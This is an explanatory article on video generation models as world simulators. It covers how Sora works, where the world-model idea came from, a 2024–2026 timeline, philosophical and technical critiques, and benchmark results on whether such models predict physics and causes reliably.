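# Video generation models as world simulators, and the social consequences of releasing them

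## How video generation models work and how they came to be called world simulators

A video generation model is a neural network that produces video, often with sound, from a text description, a still image or another video. Most people know these models as a way to make short clips of things that never happened, but several of the companies that build them also see them as possible simulators of the world. To continue a scene convincingly, a model has to predict with some accuracy how a ball bounces and what stays in place while the camera points elsewhere. A model that did this accurately enough could stand in for the real world when engineers train robots or scientists run experiments.

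OpenAI gave this ambition its best-known name, "world simulators". On 15 February 2024 it showed the first clips from its model Sora and published a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, by Tim Brooks, Bill Peebles and eleven colleagues. The report outlined how Sora worked and argued that larger models of the same kind could become simulators of the physical world. In September 2025 OpenAI built a social app around Sora's successor. It closed the app in April 2026 but continued the simulation research.

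### Compressing the video and cutting it up

One minute of raw video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second comes to about nine billion numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel in every frame. Sora instead works on a latent representation, a much smaller block of numbers that one network produces by compressing the clip in both space and time. A companion network, the decoder, turns such blocks back into pixels. Nearly all large image and video models now work in a latent space, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

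The next step cuts the compressed block into spacetime patches, each covering a small area of the frame over a short time. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles, who led the Sora team, described a patch as a little cuboid. Sora works with patches the way ChatGPT works with tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Photographs can be cut into patches too, because each can be treated as a one-frame video. OpenAI could therefore train Sora on videos and images of many shapes and lengths without cropping them to a standard format. When its researchers compared Sora with a version trained on square crops, that version sometimes left its subject half out of view. To generate a bigger or longer video, Sora uses a bigger grid of patches.

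OpenAI did not publish the dimensions of its patches. As an illustration, suppose that compression shrinks each frame eightfold in height and width and merges every four frames into one, and that each patch covers two by two cells of the result. A ten-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second would then become 216,000 patches.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Sora is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to make video by learning to clean it. In training, a program takes the patches of a real clip, *x*, and mixes them with random noise, *ε*:

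*x*ₜ = *a*ₜ*x* + *b*ₜ*ε*

The step number *t* fixes the proportions. When *t* is small the picture still shows through, and at the largest *t* there is practically nothing left but noise. The network receives the noisy patches together with a written description of the clip, and has to predict the clean patches. (Peebles, in the interview, gave the noise as the thing to predict. The two tasks come to the same, because anyone who has the mixture, the proportions and one ingredient can work out the other.)

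To make a video, the model starts from a grid of noise. Guided by the user's text, it estimates what the clean video might look like, removes a little of the noise based on that estimate, and repeats the process on the result. After many rounds, the patches are clean and the decoder turns them into pixels.

Text can steer the video only if the model is trained on videos with good descriptions, and few videos come with one. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to write detailed captions and ran it over the whole training set. When a user types a short prompt, a GPT language model expands it into a long description, and Sora generates the video from that description rather than from the user's own words. Sora also accepts images and video as input, so it can animate a still image, extend a clip forwards or backwards in time, or create a transition between two unrelated clips.

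### Why it helps to process the whole clip at once

The network that removes the noise is a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. In its central operation, attention, each token takes in information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant the network calculates them to be. Image diffusion models had commonly used a different design, the U-Net. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Saining Xie (2022) replaced it with a transformer working on latent patches and found that image quality rose steadily with the amount of computation, whether they made the network deeper or wider or gave it more patches. They measured quality with FID, a statistic for how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, where lower is better. Their largest models reached 2.27 on a standard test with images 256 pixels square, a record at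 the time. They named the design the diffusion transformer, and Peebles has since said that most of Sora's competitors in the United States and China use it.

In Sora, every patch can draw on every other patch in the clip, earlier or later. Peebles credits this with object permanence, meaning that things continue to exist while out of view. Suppose a dog walks behind a parked van and reappears on the other side. A model that generates the video frame by frame can use the earlier frames of the dog but cannot revise them, and small errors in each frame feed into the next, so the dog's coat can change colour or the dog can fail to reappear. A diffusion transformer generates the whole clip together. While the clip is still noisy, patches from before and after the dog passes the van exchange information, and each denoising step can make the dog more consistent between the two.

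Sora's design does not guarantee that a dog passing behind a van will reappear. The model keeps no list of objects and their positions, and any consistency in its videos comes from training on footage in which hidden objects reappear.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For the 216,000 patches in the example above, full attention has to process about 47 billion pairs, and doubling the clip's length quadruples that number. A Sora clip took minutes to generate, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A viewer also cannot intervene halfway through, because the model generates the beginning and the ending together. Developers of interactive world models, which respond to the user's actions as they go, have had to work around this. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), from the video company Runway, describes starting with a whole-clip model and retraining it to generate video in order,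 at 24 frames a second and with no fixed end.

### What OpenAI inferred from Sora's clips

The 2024 report became famous for describing abilities that OpenAI had not specifically built into Sora. When the camera moved, people and scenery shifted as they would in three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects often persisted while out of sight, and a character could keep the same appearance across several shots. Some actions had lasting effects, so a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas and a man who bit into a burger left bite marks. When the prompt mentioned "Minecraft", Sora produced footage resembling the video game, including both the scenery and the player's moves. OpenAI's researchers had given the model no explicit rules about objects or three dimensions. They called these capabilities emergent and described them as "purely phenomena of scale".

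"Purely" looks too strong given what Peebles said later. In the interview he called the diffusion transformer a powerful inductive bias for video, meaning a design that favours certain solutions before training begins. He attributed object permanence to the exchange of information between patches, and said it appeared only above a certain amount of training computation. Both can be true, but if the design contributed, it is less clear that more computation alone will supply the missing abilities.

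Sora's simulations also had many flaws. Sora could not model shattering glass, long clips lost coherence, and objects appeared from nowhere. Food sometimes changed when somebody ate it, but not always.

OpenAI drew a large conclusion from this mixture, and worded it more strongly at the end of its report than at the start. In the first paragraph, OpenAI writes that the results "suggest" that scaling up video models is a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. In the last, it believes that Sora's capabilities "demonstrate" this, and it extends the claim to simulators of the digital world too, and of "the objects, animals and people that live within them". The title presents video models as world simulators already, rather than as a path towards them. OpenAI went further on its launch page, where it called the ability to understand and simulate the real world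 an important milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The evidence for these claims consists of example clips. OpenAI described its evaluation as qualitative and left out the details of the model, so outsiders could not repeat the work. It gave no success rates, saying only that Sora keeps track of things "often, though not always" and "can sometimes" simulate an action that changes the scene. OpenAI did state that the videos on its launch page came straight from Sora without modification, but that doesn't show how many attempts each clip took.

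The researchers showed videos generated from the same prompts at successive stages of training, and the pictures plainly get better as computation increases. Peebles and Xie had measured a similar effect for still images. Both results concern how good the output looks. OpenAI offered no measurement of whether a model's mistakes about glass and hamburgers shrink at the same pace. The inference that scaling also improves a model's physics may still be right, but in February 2024 it was an extrapolation from appearance.

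### Where the idea came from

The idea of a network that learns an environment well enough to stand in for it is older than Sora. The usual reference is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. In this tradition, a world model is a system's internal representation of its environment, which it uses to predict what will happen next, including after its own actions. Ha and Schmidhuber split their program into a large world model and a small controller. One part of the world model compressed each image from a video game, and another, trained on recorded play, predicted the next compressed image. The controller chose the moves and could practise entirely inside these predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber called a dream, before playing the actual game.

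In a task built on the shooter *Doom*, a controller trained inside the model's simulation worked in the actual game without further training. In a car-racing game, the method produced the first controller to pass the score that researchers conventionally count as solving the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the pairing of model and controller to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber, and credits the 2018 work with making it succeed at scale on raw images.

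OpenAI's references include Ha and Schmidhuber and a 2017 paper by Silvia Chiappa and colleagues, *Recurrent environment simulators*, so both words in "world simulator" were already in use. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) dates that video company's research on "General World Models" to two years earlier, shortly before Sora. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* also said that the idea of video models as world models was not new. Sora brought the idea to a far larger audience, with clips that anyone could judge by eye.

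### Chronology

- 15 February 2024: OpenAI announced Sora and published the technical report, without opening the model to the public.
- 9 December 2024: OpenAI released a faster version, Sora Turbo, to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with clips of up to 20 seconds. It conceded in OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) that the model often generated unrealistic physics.
- 5 August 2025: Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced an interactive world model that a user could walk around in. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, put its consistency at a few minutes.
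- 30 September 2025: OpenAI released Sora 2, which added speech and sound effects. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) the team likened the first Sora to GPT-1, an early language model, and the new one to the much more capable GPT-3.5. On the same day OpenAI launched the Sora app for iPhone, by invitation, in the United States and Canada. Users could record their face and voice and appear in generated videos.
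- 11 December 2025: Runway announced GWM-1, its first family of general world models.
- 29 January 2026: Google gave some paying subscribers in the United States access to Genie 3, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, announced.
- 24 March 2026: OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. A spokesperson told reporters for Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* that the research team would continue with world simulation, for robotics.
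- 26 April 2026: OpenAI shut down the Sora website and app. In OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* it set 24 September as the closing date for the programming interface, through which other companies' software used the model.
- 1 September 2026: World Labs, a company that builds world models, introduced one that also works with three-dimensional scenes. In World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) the company describes a diffusion transformer that improves with more training computation, and expects the trend to hold.
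- 3 September 2026: Runway showed GWM Worlds 2, which added generated sound to its interactive worlds.
- 13 October 2026: News spread of a possible second life for Sora, after a report in The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Yang (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, summarised it: OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that Peebles had founded with the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, which would turn it into a tool for film-makers. The two sides had not settled terms.
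- 27 October 2026: Google DeepMind announced Genie 4. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, presented it as real-time interactive world simulation with sound.
- 18 November 2026: Google began opening Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, as Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced. Developers could also build on it through Google's programming interface, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026), which appeared the next day.

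## What it would mean for a video model to simulate the world

OpenAI's phrase "world simulator" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for the others:

1. The output is plausible. It looks like something that could have happened.
2. The network represents the scene. While it generates a clip, it keeps track internally of objects, depth and motion.
3. The network predicts consequences. Given a scene and an action, or some other change, it generates what would follow.
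4. The predictions are reliable. They are right often enough for somebody to act on them.

A computer-generated explosion in a film can look perfect even if nobody calculated how the building would really fall. A model can also predict very well without producing any images. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by predicting ahead in an abstract code of its own. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that MuZero never reconstructs what the board looks like.

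Companies differ on which of these they mean. When Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers, Rivas and colleagues wrote that a world model must predict how actions affect an environment. Runway's definition requires an internal representation that the system uses to simulate future events. The clips OpenAI offered in 2024 are direct evidence about plausibility and only indirect evidence about the rest. Researchers have started to test these separately. *WorldSimBench* has one evaluation for how generated videos look and another for whether they can guide actions.

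### Predicting a clip and predicting what an action does

A text-to-video model such as Sora learns to draw samples from

*p*(video | text)

which is the probability of each possible clip, first frame to last, given a description. A world model in the reinforcement-learning tradition learns something else:

*p*(next state | current state, action)

Zidan and colleagues describe a fuller version that also predicts the next observation (what the agent will see) and the reward (how well it is doing). A program can feed each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, and so try out several courses of action before taking any. In their account, three properties separate a world model from an ordinary predictor: it responds to actions, it can run for many steps, and something uses its predictions to make decisions. It does not have to reproduce the world in full detail, so a model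 for a warehouse robot can ignore the pattern on the floor.

The second formula fixes the present and leaves only the future open, whereas in the first, the text may describe the ending and the model can generate any beginning that leads to it. If a user asks for a woman who tosses a crumpled receipt over her shoulder into a bin, a good clip starts with a throw that is on target, so it can't be used to predict where her next throw will land.

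Sora can also extend an existing video, which brings it closer to prediction because the opening is then given. The difficulty that remains is that it learned from footage, and footage shows what usually follows what. Take a large collection of dashboard videos. Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of them, and the wipers are on in 95 per cent of the rainy clips and 1 per cent of the dry ones. Among clips with the wipers on, the share with rain is

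0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

When a car's wipers are on, the chance of rain is 91 per cent, so wipers are a very good sign of rain. But if somebody switches on the wipers of a randomly chosen car, the chance of rain stays at 10 per cent. Statisticians write the first quantity as *P*(rain | wipers on) and the second as *P*(rain | do(wipers on)), where "do" marks an intervention. More footage of the same kind makes the estimate of 91 per cent more precise but doesn't move it towards 10 per cent.

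Adding an action to the formula does not by itself fix this problem. A model can learn that wipers don't cause rain if the current state includes the weather, but if the weather is out of shot, it will again predict rain when the wipers are turned on. For the prediction to hold under intervention, either the state must include whatever influenced both the action and the outcome, or the training data must contain actions chosen regardless of circumstances, such as a robot's random movements. Ordinary video guarantees neither, but it contains many near-experiments, such as toddlers dropping spoons, and in simple mechanics most of the causes are visible. The problem is likely to be worse for driving or human behaviour than for falling objects.

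### What might be happening inside the network

The philosopher Raphaël Millière addressed OpenAI's claim in a 2024 essay, *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* He argued that Sora runs no simulation in the traditional sense. The traditional kind is easy to describe. The physics engine in a video game stores a position *x* and a velocity *v* for each object, and many times a second it applies explicit rules, such as these for a falling ball:

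*v*ₙₑₓₜ = *v* + *g*Δ*t*

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *x* + *v*ₙₑₓₜΔ*t*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is a short interval of time. A separate program then draws the result. Sora has no such rules. Each of its denoising steps covers the entire clip, so the fortieth step does not correspond to a later moment in the clip than the tenth.

Millière thinks Sora may still represent some physical properties, but that its behaviour alone cannot show whether it does. A network that tracks every object's distance from the camera might produce the same clip as one that relies on a huge number of visual patterns, such as distant things being small, hazy and high in the frame. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, describe the debate as a choice between sophisticated pixel predictors and world models that discover laws of physics. A network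 could also fall between the two, for example by representing depth well but momentum poorly.

To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small program that tries to read a property such as depth from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information. But a network can carry information that it never uses, so the researchers then alter the activity and check whether the picture changes to match. Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg did both with an image diffusion model in 2023. They found a representation of depth early in the denoising, when a person would see little but noise, and changing it changed the image. This is decent evidence that diffusion models can represent the layout of a scene, but it comes from still images and doesn't show that the models represent mass or force.

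In the Sequoia Capital interview, Peebles argued from language models that a video model should go further. To predict the next word well across enough text, he said, a network has to develop an internal representation of how the world works, and video is analogous and in many ways more explicit. The same network has to continue a cartoon, a film set and a conversation, which puts pressure on it to learn whatever these have in common. Storing every clip separately would take far too much capacity, but a short rule such as "unsupported things fall" helps with millions of them.

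The argument is a good reason to expect some internal model of the world, but a weaker reason to expect an accurate one. Training reduces average error on the footage, and a shortcut that works on nearly all the footage does that about as well as a law of nature. Mistakes in small objects also add little to the average. A basketball 20 pixels across fills about one three-thousandth of a 1280 by 720 frame, so a network that gets the crowd, the floor and the players right but shows the ball passing through the backboard has made only a small error by that measure, even though it got the one important event wrong. Peebles also acknowledged that the team sometimes chose training data to make the model fun. People love generating anime, for example, but an animated flying dragon is probably not much use for learning aerodynamics.

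### A Kantian objection

In *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model*, Zhang (2024) argues that more training could not fix this for Sora. Zhang draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that perception reaches us in fragments and that the mind has to assemble them into one ordered world. According to Zhang, this requires a representation of separate objects, an "a priori law of change" that governs how objects move and alter over space and time, and Kant's categories, which are basic forms of thought such as number, cause and necessity. For example, Zhang says that whether we see a vase or two faces in a drawing that can be either depends on whether we take it as one object or two. We use cause and effect to understand that the ball moved because the bat hit it, and so which came first.

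On this view, Sora is permanently dreaming. It composes videos from past experience without a law of change or categories to keep events in order, and a larger version would only dream in more detail. Zhang also examined V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns from video without generating any, and argues that it has part of the law of change but also lacks the categories and cannot use past experience.

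The best reply draws partly on Zhang's own remedy, which is to train a network on shuffled fragments of video until its output matches that of a network that saw them in order. If this would work, the missing structure can be learned, and the complaint is about Sora's training task rather than about learning from video in general. Later work on V-JEPA also suggests this. The Decoder reported that the model had learned to identify physically implausible events with high accuracy through observation, without any built-in knowledge of physics. Millière's caution applies here too, since strange clips do not prove that a network lacks a concept of cause, just as good clips do not prove that it has one.

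### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

When Sora appeared, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, said that generating pixels in order to model the world for action was "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as an older approach to classification that most researchers had given up. According to The Decoder, his reason was that text consists of a finite number of symbols, so a language model can give each possible next word a probability, but a video frame is a point in a continuous space with millions of dimensions, and nobody can list the possible next frames. Most of the uncertainty is also about details that don't matter. Wind can move ten thousand leaves on a tree in countless ways, and a model that generates pixels has to use computation to draw every leaf, even if the only question is whether a branch will hit a car.

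His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the design behind V-JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into a compact summary, and another predicts the summary of the hidden part. The summary can leave out the leaves because nobody needs to turn it back into a picture. This should avoid a problem seen in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system, whose image compressor reproduced brick patterns on the walls of *Doom* but lost tiles on the racetrack that mattered for driving.

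LeCun's argument has aged badly as a forecast about generation. A model that had to give one best guess for the leaves would average all the possibilities into a green blur, but a diffusion model generates one of them in sharp detail. Sora also uses compressed patches rather than raw pixels, although the patches have to keep enough detail for the decoder to rebuild the picture. Leaving out detail is risky too, because somebody or something has to determine which details are irrelevant, and one as small as a hairline crack can affect whether a glass breaks.

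LeCun makes a stronger argument in a post that VIVE, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, quotes on its blog. Many different videos would count as plausible, he wrote, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". A planner needs more than one. Suppose a robot carrying a full glass across a room will spill it one time in twenty. A video of the glass arriving safely is a good sample but a bad basis for a decision. Generating a thousand videos and counting the spills is a sound method if spills are as frequent in the videos as in reality, and no single clip can show whether they are.

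LeCun has not softened his criticism of pixel prediction. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he had left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI. Leiphone covered his September 2026 talk at a computer-vision conference in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, with a headline in which he dismisses pixel prediction as a false problem.

### The missed basketball shot

OpenAI's favourite example when it released Sora 2 was a missed basketball shot. Earlier video models tended to follow the prompt at the expense of physics, so the ball could bend through the air into the hoop. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that in Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard "most of the time". He called this the difference between a model failure, where the video gets the physics wrong, and an agent failure, where the physics is right but the player Sora is implicitly simulating misses.

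The rebound is straightforward evidence that Sora's output is plausible, since players do miss and balls do bounce. It is also progress on the first Sora, whose surreal physics included basketballs that passed through rims and exploded, according to Marcus in *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*. However, "most of the time" is too vague to count as a success rate.

The case that Sora represents the ball and the board is weaker. To draw a convincing bounce, the network has to make the ball's path after the impact fit its path before and the position of the board, and some internal record of all three would help. But missed shots are common in sports footage, and Sora may have learned only what a miss looks like. *Thinking in Video* (2026) warns that convincing sequences from video generators in general may reflect memorised appearances. A more telling test would be to prompt Sora for a backboard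 tilted by twenty degrees or a ball made of wet clay. According to *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, a model that had learned the true law should cope with unfamiliar cases.

The claim that the model simulates a player needs separate evidence. A simpler explanation for the miss is that "a player takes a free throw" leaves the result open, and some of the matching footage shows misses. Explaining the miss as the player's failure also makes the claim hard to refute, since almost any departure from the prompt could be blamed on somebody in the video. The misses would be stronger evidence if they followed the pattern of a real player's misses, for example by becoming more frequent with distance or with a defender in the way.

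A rebound in a clip that Sora generated from text is very little evidence that the model can predict consequences, because Sora generated the throw and the bounce together and nobody varied the throw. To test this, an experimenter would have to give the model the same opening seconds several times, changing only the angle at which the ball leaves the hand, and check whether the rebound changes as it should.

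Reliability is the most demanding requirement. Suppose the ball hits the board at 6 metres per second and a height of 3 metres, and keeps three-quarters of its speed. Ignoring spin and any vertical speed at impact, it comes back at 4.5 metres per second and lands about 3.5 metres from the board. If Sora makes the ball return 10 per cent too fast, it lands about 35 centimetres further out. Hardly any viewer would notice, but a robot using Sora's prediction to catch the ball would miss it. Peebles seems to agree that Sora 2 is not yet reliable enough. He said that running scientific experiments inside a model will probably need one more step change in quality.

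### Models that respond to the user

Interactive world models come much closer to the second formula. They generate video in order, and each new stretch depends on what came before and on what the user has just done:

*p*(next frames | earlier frames, actions so far, description of the world)

The model uses earlier frames in place of a stored state of the world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that when a Genie 3 user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated a minute ago, and it has to do this several times a second as new inputs arrive. Genie 3 has no stored three-dimensional map, so it has to reinvent anything that has dropped out of its visual memory, which goes back about a minute.

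The models differ in what counts as an action. Runway's GWM-1 accepts camera movements, speech or robot commands, with a separately trained version for each. The robotics version can generate the outcomes of two different command sequences from the same starting scene, which Runway calls counterfactual generation. In GWM Worlds 2, the user first specifies what will persist: the scene, the characters, an opening image and the "laws". These laws are sentences, such as one saying that gravity behaves as on Earth, and no equation enforces them. The user then supplies a stream of events, which can overlap. Each event is a line of text with a start and end time, addressed to a character or to the scene. Genie 4 also takes live text instructions. According to Hadsell and colleagues, Google's language model Gemini interprets these instructions and plans what should happen as the world changes. When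 events in Genie 4 follow sensibly from one another, Gemini's planning may therefore be part of the reason.

All this supports the claim that video models can predict consequences more than it supports the other claims, because the model has to continue from a fixed past after the user intervenes. How much support it gives depends on the kind of action. A command to rotate a robot's wrist by ten degrees leaves the model to work out the outcome. "A room flooding with water", one of Runway's examples of a text action, already describes the outcome, so the model only has to illustrate it. Google's robotics experiment with Genie 4 has the same weakness. A Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders. If a caption describes the robot picking up the cup, the video may show a successful grip even if a real gripper would have slipped,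 much as older models steered the basketball into the hoop.

A test with Genie 3 avoided this. Google's researchers gave goals to SIMA, an AI agent that moves around virtual worlds, and SIMA sent only its movements to Genie 3. The world model had no access to the goals, so they could not influence the events it generated. The movements were fairly simple, though. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the narrow range of actions agents can take as one of Genie 3's limitations, and note that the agent itself does not necessarily cause changes such as new weather.

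Generating frames in order makes reliability harder because errors carry forward. At 24 frames a second, a minute takes 1,440 frames. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting error, only about 24 per cent of minute-long sessions would be free of them. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a visitor who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower. A film-maker could accept that error, but it would make the world unsuitable for an engineer testing a delivery robot. Hadsell and colleagues acknowledge that objects in Genie 4 can shift or drift, more so in longer sessions. They put its limit at around a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3.

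## What tests show about physics, causes and probabilities in generated video

A single clip of a missed basketball shot is weak evidence about a video model, so researchers have built tests that give models the same kind of problem many times and count the failures. The tests differ mainly in whether they compare a generated clip with a known equation, a film of the real event, a second clip in which one thing has changed, or the true odds. Most of them test whether a model predicts consequences, and does so reliably, rather than whether its clips look plausible.

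### Familiar and unfamiliar collisions

The most controlled experiment is in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers from scratch on simulated videos of a two-dimensional world in which balls rolled, flew in an arc or collided. Because a program produced these videos from exact equations, the team could compare a generated ball's speed with the correct speed instead of judging whether the motion looked natural.

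Kang's team gave each model a video's opening frames and had it generate the rest. When the balls' sizes and speeds fell within the range covered in training, the errors became tiny as the team added data and enlarged the model. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large or more, and more data and larger models barely reduced them. Results for new combinations of familiar objects fell between these two. As the team trained on a greater variety of combinations, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 per cent to 10 per cent.

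The failures suggest that the models were copying the most similar training example. When a model trained only on fast balls was given the start of a video with a slow ball, it made the ball speed up. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square.

This counts against the idea that predicting video forces a network to find the underlying law, at least for small models in a toy world. It is less clear how much this matters for a model trained on a large part of the internet's video. That footage includes nearly every speed at which a ball can roll, and most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things, where more variety did help. The result is more worrying for rare events such as car crashes, which engineers would most like to simulate.

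Large models seem to have a similar limit. *BRITE* (2026) covers 500 generated videos of impossible scenarios. The models easily depicted violations of social norms, such as a judge turning cartwheels in court, which only require combining familiar things in a new way. They consistently failed when the prompt called for complex physics or a change in the flow of time. Such prompts require changing a rule, as water running uphill would.

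### Generated videos against filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested existing models on real events with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments twice each from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second clips. In one experiment, a falling row of dominoes had a rubber duck in the middle. Each model received the first three seconds of a clip and generated the next five. Models that could not take video as input received only the last frame of those three seconds. A program then compared the result with the real footage.

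Motamed and colleagues compare videos using four measures, and they scaled the combined score so that a second take of the same experiment would get 100. One measure divides the area that moves in both videos by the area that moves in either. Even two takes of the same experiment reach only 0.68 on this measure, because real dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice. The other measures cover timing, the amount of movement and differences between pixels.

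Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and the original Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, even though Sora's clips looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that takes video as input, was asked to pick the generated clip out of a pair, it was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50. Some of Sora's low score comes from its frequent cuts to a new shot, which lower the score heavily but aren't mistakes about physics. Other failures were plainly physical. In a video by Runway's Gen 3, a burning match touched water, and a candle appeared from nowhere and caught light.

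Newer models score somewhat higher. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test clips and irrelevant movement in 59 of the films. They fixed these problems, changed the scoring formula and tested six models. Grok Imagine Video, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored highest, at 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo-1.5 (33.4), Wan 2.2 (32.2), Nvidia's Cosmos3-N (29.1), Sora 2 (26.5) and P-Video (25.3).

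Sora 2 scored 42.8 under the original rules in October 2025, soon after its release. That was four times the first Sora's score and higher than any of the other five models. With the same prompts, it scored 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Better prompts roughly doubled the April score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. OpenAI may have changed the model without renaming it, or changed how its service handled prompts. Its claim of a big advance in physics looks right for the version it launched, but customers may have been getting something quite different by the winter.

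These scores measure how closely a generated video matches the film of a real experiment, not the percentage of experiments a model gets right. A model loses points if a ball rolls correctly but half a second late, or if the video shows a physically possible outcome that differs from the film. The benchmark still provides some evidence about reliability because it compares videos with what really happened, and no model has reached half the maximum score.

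### Changing one detail

Physics-IQ compares each clip with one filmed outcome, which cannot show whether a model's output changes correctly when a physical detail changes. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real frame, taken from driving or robot-arm footage, but differ in one physical detail. In one pair, a car either crawls forward or launches at full power. Neither prompt includes the outcome, so the model has to predict how far the car gets.

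An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked whether each video followed its prompt, obeyed physics and kept the scene stable. It then compared the two videos in each pair, checking that the actions differed as the prompts did, the motion diverged in a physically sensible way, the background stayed the same, and the final difference was the right one. The table gives the percentage of checks that each model passed.

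| Model | Each video alone | The pair together | Right difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 46.1 | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |
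| CogVideoX1.5 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |

A model that produced two identical videos despite the changed detail would still score 25 for pairs, because it would pass the background check and fail the other three. The open models score close to that. The last column better shows whether a model predicts consequences, and by that measure even the best two are wrong more than half the time.

Models handled visible changes best. When the prompts varied force or speed, the outcome was right in 40.4 per cent of pairs. The figure was 14.2 per cent for friction and 7.4 per cent for mass, probably because a light cup and a heavy block can look alike in the opening frame.

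Cai and colleagues are particularly concerned about pairs in which both videos look flawless but fail to differ. Their figures suggest that this is fairly rare. Both videos passed every individual check in 314 pairs, and only 8.3 per cent of those pairs ended in the wrong outcome. Most failures came with a fault in at least one of the videos, which helps anyone who can inspect clips before relying on them. However, only about one in nine of the pairs that the nine models generated passed every check.

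*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) extends the problem by testing chains of events in which each step depends on the last. A physics simulator supplies the reference answer.

### Stating a cause and showing its effect

A model might contain the right answer but fail to draw it. *Thinking in Video* tested these two abilities separately, using 1,500 videos.

In the knowledge test, the video model received a single image showing 70 frames from a video in a grid, with a multiple-choice question printed above them, and had to turn it into a clip. A program transcribed the clip's soundtrack, and Gemini 3 Pro marked the answer. In the drawing test, the model received seven frames from the start of an event and had to generate what came next. Gemini marked the result against the real continuation.

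The open models Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 answered almost none of the questions correctly, yet their video continuations were moderately plausible. Answers and video matched better in Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, though still not well. The researchers also found that the causal logic was correct more reliably in the models' words than in their visuals.

The open models' near-zero result may have little to do with whether they represent causes. On an image 1280 pixels wide, each of the 70 frames is a thumbnail less than 200 pixels across, and a model trained to animate pictures was not necessarily trained to read out an answer. The gap between words and pictures is more interesting, but the words may not come from the video generator. If a language model rewrites the prompt first, as one did for the original Sora, it may already have solved the problem. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026),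 a separate model that rewrote the prompts substantially improved several video generators' scores on reasoning tasks, with no change to the generators. A correct narration is therefore weak evidence that the network drawing the picture represents the cause.

### Playing real videos backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures which videos a network rates as probable, so it relies on neither narration nor drawing. It uses real clips played in reverse, an idea taken from a study of infants. A network that has learned how the world works should rate a video of a vase assembling itself from fragments as very improbable.

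Diffusion models learn by predicting the noise added to their training data. Xie and colleagues therefore added identical noise to a clip and its reversed version and had the model predict the noise in each. A larger error generally means the model gives the clip a lower probability, so the error should be larger for the reversed version.

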